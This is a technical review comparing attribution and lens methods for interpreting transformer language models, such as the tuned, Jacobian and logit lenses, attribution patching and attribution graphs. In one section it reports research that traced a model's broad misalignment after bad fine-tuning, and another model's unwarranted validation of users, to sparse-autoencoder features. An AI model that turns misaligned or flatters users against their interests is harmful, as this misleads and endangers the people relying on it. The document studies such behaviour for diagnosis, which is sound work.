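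It is less clear whether the correction selects better heads. Gemma 3 27B was the only one of six models in which ranking heads by attention alone found a clearly more important group than ranking them by direct contribution. Disabling the top 20 heads by attention lowered answer quality to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 by direct contribution. Correcting the direct contributions with the tuned lens closed most of this gap when Gema and colleagues disabled many heads. When they disabled only a few, the uncorrected ranking did more damage than either the corrected ranking or the attention ranking. This suggests that the wrong readout direction was not the whole problem, since fixing it did not help at the top of the list.

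### A token table for each layer

Oskin objects to trained lenses because they add a second model that one must also understand. The alternative is a table of average states. To fill in the row for token $t$ at layer $l$, Oskin puts $t$ at the same position in each of $n$ texts and averages the input to that layer's MLP at that position. If $y_i^l(t)$ is this input in text $i$, the row is

$$\bar{y}^l(t) = \frac{y_1^l(t) + y_2^l(t) + \cdots + y_n^l(t)}{n}$$

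The row shows what layer $l$ typically receives as input for token $t$. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by each row, after centring both, predicts which tokens activate the neuron.

Oskin tested these predictions by putting 512 common tokens into other texts and recording which ones activated each neuron most. The table recovered 58.9% of the true top eight tokens, compared with 7% for reading the same weights through the unembedding and 1.6% by chance. Agreement fell for longer lists and dropped below chance by 256 tokens. Oskin attributes the decline to the GELU activation function, which can reorder the tokens because it is not monotone. For attention channels, whose value path is linear, agreement rose slightly with longer lists.

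These results are about what a neuron reads. To connect one component's output with a later component's input, both must be expressed in the same coordinates. When Oskin scored the writing component through the unembedding and the reading component in its own layer's frame, the scores for links between components had a correlation of −0.02. With both in the reader's frame, the correlation was +0.28, and the links beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases. Someone with only the first result would conclude that the components don't communicate. A correlation of 0.28 is still weak, and it comes from one small model, so the comparison is better evidence against using the unembedding between layers than for any particular link.

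The table also differs less from a trained lens than Oskin suggests. It requires no optimization, but it depends on the choice of texts, and other parts of the same analysis use linear maps fitted to activations to carry vectors between layers.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic take a third approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They ask how a small change to an intermediate state would affect what the model outputs, on average over many contexts. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect for one prompt. Averaging it over 1,000 prompts, over positions $i$ and over the same or later positions $j$ gives one matrix per layer:

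$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{j}}{\partial x^{l}_{i}}\right]_{j \ge i}, \qquad \mathrm{lens}(x^l) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(J_l\, x^l)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and $N$ is the final normalization. Setting $J_l$ to the identity gives the logit lens. The top tokens are words that the state makes the model more likely to output now or later in the text. The scores are no longer partial sums of the current logit, since $J_l$ includes the average response of later layers and positions.

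The *J-Space* article compares the two lenses on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21, and the concept ranks first in layers 22 to 24. The comparison covers only one prompt, but anyone can repeat it.

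Gurnee and colleagues ran larger comparisons on Claude models. They wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens modestly on two and substantially on four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on two sets.

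In roughly the first third of the model, none of the lenses gave meaningful readouts. The Jacobian lens then began to show intermediate concepts, and the logit lens caught up from about 60% of the way through. In the last few layers, the readouts of all three agreed. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice, and for late layers there is little reason to train anything more complicated.

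### Does a trained lens find information the model uses?

A lens trained to predict the model's output may succeed by using information that later layers use differently or not at all. Suppose one coordinate of an early state records only that the answer should be a colour. If "red" is the most common answer in the training texts, the lens can learn to predict "red" from this coordinate. Its prediction will often be correct, even though the model has not yet computed the answer.

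Gurnee and colleagues found similar behaviour on a prompt with the unstated intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only meaningless fragments before 58%, but later showed "Mars" and "red". They chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, so the six larger sets are better evidence of how common it is.

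The strongest evidence comes from the first third of the model, where the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias $b_l$, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. The advantage therefore came from a vector that is the same on every input, so the better predictions in these layers gave no information about the state the lens was supposed to read.

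The model may still use the tuned lens's directions. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the residual stream and measured how much the output distribution changed. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions had roughly twice the effect of removing those of either other lens. Removing the tuned lens's directions had about the same effect as removing those of the logit lens, which involves no training. The objection applies more clearly to the tuned lens's top-ranked words, which are often guesses about the final answer, than to every direction it finds.

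Which lens is best also depends on the purpose. The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. The tuned lens is therefore a reasonable way to measure how early the output becomes predictable. The Jacobian lens has better support as a way to find what the model has computed so far, although that support comes from its developers' own tests, for which they chose intermediates that were single tokens. Because the Jacobian lens uses an averaged derivative, it may also be wrong about a particular prompt, so a claim that the model used a concept there still needs an intervention.

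Whichever map is applied first, the readout can only consist of tokens. In a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens gave the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant for longer words from the average state just before each word, but it sometimes gave the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. They also approximated intermediate states with combinations of up to about 25 of the Jacobian lens's token directions, which typically accounted for no more than 10% of the variance. A short list of words therefore omits most of what an intermediate state contains.

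## Following contributions through attention and MLP layers by holding nonlinearities fixed

DLA leaves out indirect effects, and measuring them by ablation takes a forward pass for every component. Another family of methods uses less compute. It starts from a recorded run and holds each nonlinear operation at the value it had there. The network then becomes a linear map, so one can trace a logit back through it to earlier components and to the input tokens.

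### What freezing does

Holding the nonlinearities fixed means fixing the attention weights, the gate values in the MLP layers and the scales of all the normalizations. With its attention weights fixed, a head computes a weighted sum of linearly transformed states. Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies a gate value by a linear function of the normalized stream, so its output is linear in the stream once the gate and the scale are fixed.

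Nguyễn (2024), in *Logit Prisms*, works out the algebra. Suppose an earlier component wrote $c$ at position $j$, and a head in layer $l$ reads it from position $i$. With RMSNorm, the contribution of $c$ to token $t$ through that head is

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{s}\; u_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot W_O W_V \left(\gamma^l \odot \frac{c}{s_j^l}\right)\right)$$

where $s_j^l$ and $\gamma^l$ are the scale and gain of the normalization before the head. This is the source-token score from earlier, with the value vector split one step further. It covers only the path that runs from the head straight to the unembedding. Longer paths pass through more layers and pick up one more fixed matrix at each.

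Nguyễn traced the prompt "The capital city of France is" in gemma-2b, a small Google model. Attention layer 15 pushed the output toward "Paris" over other capitals, mostly through head 6 reading from "France". Nguyễn then split the state at "France" by component and found that the word's own embedding supplied the largest part. When Nguyễn applied the same frozen matrix to the embeddings of other countries, it mapped them to their capitals too. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, because a map frozen on one prompt need not work for another. However, the test covered only a handful of countries and took head 6's attention to "France" as given.

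### The same run, frozen in different ways

Fixing the nonlinearities still leaves a choice of linear function to put in their place. The one-number toy model from the start of the report shows this. Its embedding writes 2, component A adds 3, component B adds $-\max(0, x-4)$, and the unembedding doubles the result to give a logit of 8. At $x = 5$, B writes −1. Two linear functions that agree with B at this point are:

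- its tangent, $-x + 4$, which has the same slope as B
- a fixed ratio, $-0.2x$, which passes through zero

| | DLA | Traced with the tangent | Traced with the ratio | Fall in the logit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Component A | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Component B | −2 | passed back | passed back | −2 |
| Constant | 0 | 8 | 0 | |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 8 | |

All three attributions add up to the logit. The tangent attributes nothing to A because B would exactly cancel any small increase in A. The ratio happens to come closer to the effect of removal here, but neither reproduces it.

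Products cause a similar ambiguity. If a neuron multiplies a gate value of 3 by a linear value of 4, its output is 12. Holding the gate fixed attributes all 12 to the components that produced the linear value, while holding the linear value fixed attributes all 12 to the components that produced the gate value. Attributing 6 to each group is just as exact. The same ambiguity arises in attention, which multiplies attention weights by value vectors.

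### Exact linear maps for one input

Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied the ratio version to entire models in 2025. A Swish activation, for example, computes $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, and Golden treats the sigmoid as a constant. The code does the same with attention weights and normalization scales by detaching them from the gradient computation, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The derivative of the final hidden vector $y$ with respect to each input embedding $x_i$ is then a matrix $J_i^+$, which Golden calls a detached Jacobian, and

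$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i$$

For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the sum reproduces the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. The ordinary Jacobian, computed without detaching, is far less accurate. The method needs no training, but it requires linear layers without biases, because a bias would add a term that belongs to no input token.

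For Llama 3.2 3B, each input token has its own 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, and computing the matrices for an eight-token prompt takes about 10 seconds on a GPU. A few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main input directions correspond to tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to the prompt. The main output directions correspond to plausible continuations, such as "most" and "first".

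The tiny error is good evidence that the code is correct, but weak evidence for the explanation, because infinitely many matrices map the same input vector to the same output vector. The detached Jacobian is the one that follows from Golden's choice of what to freeze. Golden says this matrix holds only at the exact input, not at nearby ones. A network with only ReLU activations and no biases would keep the same matrix for sufficiently similar inputs, but a transformer's attention weights and scales change with every input.

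### Gradients and attribution patching

An ordinary gradient replaces each nonlinearity with its tangent instead of holding it fixed, so it includes how a small change would shift attention weights and gates. Multiplying a component's output by the gradient at that output gives a linear estimate, called gradient times activation, of the effect of removing the component.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a swap instead. Activation patching takes a component's activation from a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and puts it into the run on a corrupted prompt. If $f$ is the logit difference and $a$ the activation, the estimate is

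$$f(\text{corrupted}, a \leftarrow a_{\text{clean}}) - f(\text{corrupted}) \;\approx\; \nabla_a f(\text{corrupted}) \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

This takes two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass for all the gradients. Activation patching would need 144 more forward passes to test each head in GPT-2 small once.

The toy model shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose A writes 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Restoring A raises the logit from 4 to 8, an effect of 4. In the corrupted run B is inactive, so the gradient is 2 and the estimate is 2 × 3 = 6. Using the gradient from the clean run, where B is active, would give an estimate of 0.

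Researchers had suspected that normalizations cause much of attribution patching's error in real models, because the gradient through a normalization vanishes for changes that only lengthen the residual-stream vector. Baroni and colleagues tested this with their normalization-free GPT-2 small. They used 480 prompts from the indirect-object task, paired each with versions that had the names in other orders, and patched the whole residual stream before each layer at each position. For each layer, they added up the absolute errors of attribution patching over all positions. They subtracted the normalization-free model's total from that of the fine-tuned control, which still has its normalizations.

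A positive difference would mean removing normalization had helped. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the other nonlinearities, attention and the MLPs. That is reasonable for this setting, but they deliberately chose whole stream states because attribution patching was known to do badly there, so the result doesn't show how large the errors are for single heads.

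### A unit that is switched off

The clearest failure needs only one neuron. Let its output be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_1 = 1, \quad x_2 = 2$$

where ReLU passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron receives −1 and outputs 0. Its gate is closed, so the tangent and the fixed ratio are both zero, and so are the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$. They add up to the output exactly. But removing $x_2$ changes the output from 0 to 1. The input that kept the neuron silent gets no credit for doing so.

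Smooth activation functions make this failure less severe. With Swish ($\beta = 1$) and the same inputs, the neuron outputs −0.27, and freezing the sigmoid gives $x_2$ an attribution of −0.54. Removing $x_2$ raises the output by 1, so the attribution has the right sign and about half the right size. The improvement disappears when $x_2$ suppresses the neuron strongly. With $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 10$, the attribution of $x_2$ is −0.07, while removing it raises the output by 5.

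Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over many points between a baseline and the actual input, can correct the error if the baseline is right. Moving $x_2$ from 0 to 2 while $x_1$ stays at 1 gives a slope of −1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope of −0.5 times the change of 2 gives −1, the correct effect. Scaling both inputs up from zero together fails because $x_1 - x_2$ is then never positive, so the slope is zero along the whole path.

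An exact sum for one input therefore doesn't predict what happens when the input changes. The problem is worst for suppression, where the evidence that one component had an effect is that another was inactive.

### Latent attribution

Feature-based methods face the same limits, but they can use attribution to choose a few features to test properly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to find the features behind unwanted behaviour. Their sparse autoencoder typically has two million features (which they call latents), far too many to ablate one by one.

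For a feature with direction $d_i$ and a prompt token $\tau$, let $a_\tau$ be the model's activation vector at a middle layer, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, and $g_\tau$ the gradient of the loss on a given completion. The attribution is

$$\delta_{i,\tau} = -(g_\tau \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_\tau - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The attribution estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation along $d_i$ were set to its average. For example, if the gradient along $d_i$ is −0.2 and the activation is 5 against an average of 1, the attribution is 0.8, which means the feature made the completion more likely. The estimate is poor where the gradient changes between the average and the actual value, for instance when the gradient is taken on the flat part of a sigmoid.

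They averaged the scores over the tokens of the prompt and took the difference in this average between two completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. This removes much of what the completions have in common. They used 35 pairs of completions for a model that had become more broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs for another model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

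They then tested the top 100 features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model writes. More of these features changed the behaviour than of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. The same feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, came first in both experiments. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

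The steering results support using the ranking to find features that can cause a behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the attribution was accurate for the original completions, because steering strongly along a direction in new completions is a different intervention from setting that direction to its average in an original one.

### Attribution graphs

Latent attribution scores features one at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that also traces how features act on one another. They avoid having to freeze MLP gates by replacing the MLPs. Their cross-layer transcoder learns features that read the stream at one layer and help to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

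$$\hat m^l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to l}\, f^k$$

where $f^k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$. They trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

For a given prompt, they fix the attention weights and normalization scales at their recorded values and add back whatever the transcoder failed to rebuild. The result is a graph with nodes for active features, input embeddings, reconstruction errors and output logits. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $r$ is

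$$E_{s \to r} = f_s\, w_{s \to r}$$

where $w_{s \to r}$ adds up all the linear paths between them through residual connections and frozen heads. The edges into a feature sum to the input of its activation function, which is zero below a learned threshold. Computing the graph takes roughly one backward pass for each active feature.

With the error nodes included, the frozen model reproduces the original activations and logits exactly, again by construction. A harder test leaves out the errors and lets the model recompute attention and normalization. In the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, then gave the same top token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier tokens is probably higher.

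The error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. This matters most on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in garbled spelling, and it refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

A more typical case is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG". To check this, the researchers negated the activations of groups of features and reran the later layers. Negating a word's features reduced the activation of the features for its first letter, as expected from the graph.

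The checks match the predictions more closely in some cases than in others. For "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91, but by the same reasoning it should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

#### How well the graphs predict interventions

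To measure indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. They then multiply the edges along each path and add up the results for all paths. If a feature supplies 60% of the input to another, which supplies half of the input to a logit, that path contributes 0.3. They compared these scores with ablations of every feature on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. Influence predicted effects on the model's output better than the direct edges alone did.

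These results support using the graphs to find candidate mechanisms, but the tests are weaker than they seem. The comparison ignores signs, so it can't show whether the graph correctly identifies one feature as promoting or suppressing another. The interventions also keep attention weights fixed, as the graph does. The paper points out that a direct effect of one feature on another is then nearly certain to appear, so only the indirect effects are a real test.

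One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the frozen model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over later layers. The frozen model predicted the size of the changes less accurately than their direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization scales cause the errors in size, but they did not test this separately, and the result from Baroni and colleagues is a reason not to assume that normalization explains most of the error.

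The graphs also have the ReLU problem. A feature with inputs of +3 and −2.5 and a threshold of 1 stays inactive, so by default the graph omits both the feature and its suppression. This happened when features for well-known people suppressed features for being unable to answer. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active on at least one of the two.

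A cross-layer feature can hide steps as well. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder shows only features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the original model may work in a different order. The longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the shorter graph does not show.

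### Why a head attended where it did

Freezing attention patterns lets us trace what information a head moved, but not why it attended to that position. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the important step, that a head can find this token because "Aunt" comes before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label "B" in the prompt, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

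The missing part is the attention score. With normalization scales fixed, and leaving out biases and position encoding, it is a sum over pairs of component outputs, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b (W_Q c_{a,i}) \cdot (W_K c_{b,j})$$

If 100 features are active at each position, one head's score for one pair of positions has 10,000 terms. Two methods from 2026 avoid listing them all.

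#### Target propagation

Jantsch and colleagues carry the token's unembedding vector backwards through the layers. At each layer, they add to it the directions in which a change to the input would raise the layer's contribution to the token. The result at a given point is an effective target, and they score anything written there by its dot product with that target. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score all components and input tokens.

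To deal with products, they divide the credit. In their main experiments, half of a neuron's credit goes through its gate and half through its linear value. For a head, half goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys. The route through the attention scores depends on

$$\delta_{ij} = A_{ij}\, (v_j - \bar v_i) \cdot \lambda_i$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the head's weighted average value vector and $\lambda_i$ is the effective target in the head's coordinates. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on "Mary", whose value scores 5 for the target, and 40% on "John", whose value scores 0. The average is 3, so $\delta$ is 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 1.2 for "Mary" and −1.2 for "John". A component that raised the attention score for "Mary" therefore gets positive credit, while frozen attention would give it none.

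However, this credit is a slope, and it vanishes when a head puts all its attention weight on one token. If that token is "Mary", the head's average value equals the value of "Mary", so $\delta$ is zero. The components that directed the head's attention to "Mary" then get no credit through this route.

Jantsch and colleagues compared their scores with activation patching for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 200 prompts from the indirect-object task:

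| Comparison with activation patching | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear correlation over all heads | 0.80 |
| Shared heads among the top 20 | 70% |
| Rank correlation among heads with a clear effect | 0.905 |
| Rank correlation over all heads | 0.39 |

The figure in the last row is low because about 900 of the heads had a negligible effect, so their order is mostly noise. The method seems reliable for finding the main heads on this task, but not for ranking the rest.

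Another test kept only the highest-ranked heads and neurons, or removed them, and measured the probability of the correct token. On factual prompts, target propagation did much better than all the other methods, including attribution patching. On the indirect-object task, its overall score of 86.9 was slightly above attribution patching's 84.4 but below the 92.9 for simply ranking heads by the size of their activations. However, target propagation needed only a tiny fraction of the components to raise the probability above its original value, an advantage that the overall score doesn't reflect. The probability fell again as opposing components were added back.

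The experiments also suggest how much is left out by freezing attention and gates. When the researchers varied how credit was split on factual prompts, the ranking of components was best with about 20% on values and 80% on gates, queries and keys. For ranking input tokens, the best share for values was 50 to 70%. Gates, queries and keys, which control where information goes, may therefore matter more for finding a mechanism than for finding the relevant words.

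The scores no longer add up exactly, because approximating the softmax loses some credit at each layer. They also start from a single logit, so a component that helps only by lowering competitors' logits gets no credit. The paper gives the negative name movers in GPT-2 small as an example of what the method misses, which is an odd choice because DLA does find them.

#### Key-value attribution

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, divide the credit by shares instead of slopes. The basic version of their method, UNPACK, holds the query fixed, so the attention score becomes a sum over the components that wrote to the position being read. The earlier example then has 100 terms instead of 10,000 pairs.

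A component affects a head's attention pattern only if it changes the scores of some positions relative to others, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence on a head by the standard deviation of what it adds across positions. A component that adds 2 to the score of "Mary" and 0 to the score of "John" has an influence of 1, and one that adds 2 to both has an influence of 0.

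One method of tracing a prediction starts from each component's DLA score and passes it backward through the model. It first divides a head's score among the positions the head read, according to how much each contributed to the predicted token. It then divides each position's credit among the components that contributed to the head's attention score there, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this until all credit reaches the input embeddings. Unlike in target propagation, credit still passes through a head that puts all its attention weight on one position. However, the basic version gives no credit to the components that supplied the content the head copied. Another version splits the credit equally between queries, keys and values.

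MLPs work similarly, with neurons in place of positions. Inactive neurons receive no credit at the first step, so a component that helped by silencing a neuron gets no credit through that neuron.

On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, the method gave the most credit to the correct name in 97% of cases. It also recovered the three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described, including whether each ran through queries, keys or values. The model copies the correct name from the prompt, so ranking it first is easy. A better test compares the two mentions of the other name. The first mention kept strong credit for predicting that name, while the second, which lets the model detect the repetition, lost it. This pattern was absent on control prompts with three different names and recurred in five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

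The controls make it likely that the method picks up the detection of the repeated name. Chen and colleagues also report that knockout experiments support their influence scores. All this evidence comes from one well-studied task with a single repeated name, where researchers already knew what to look for.
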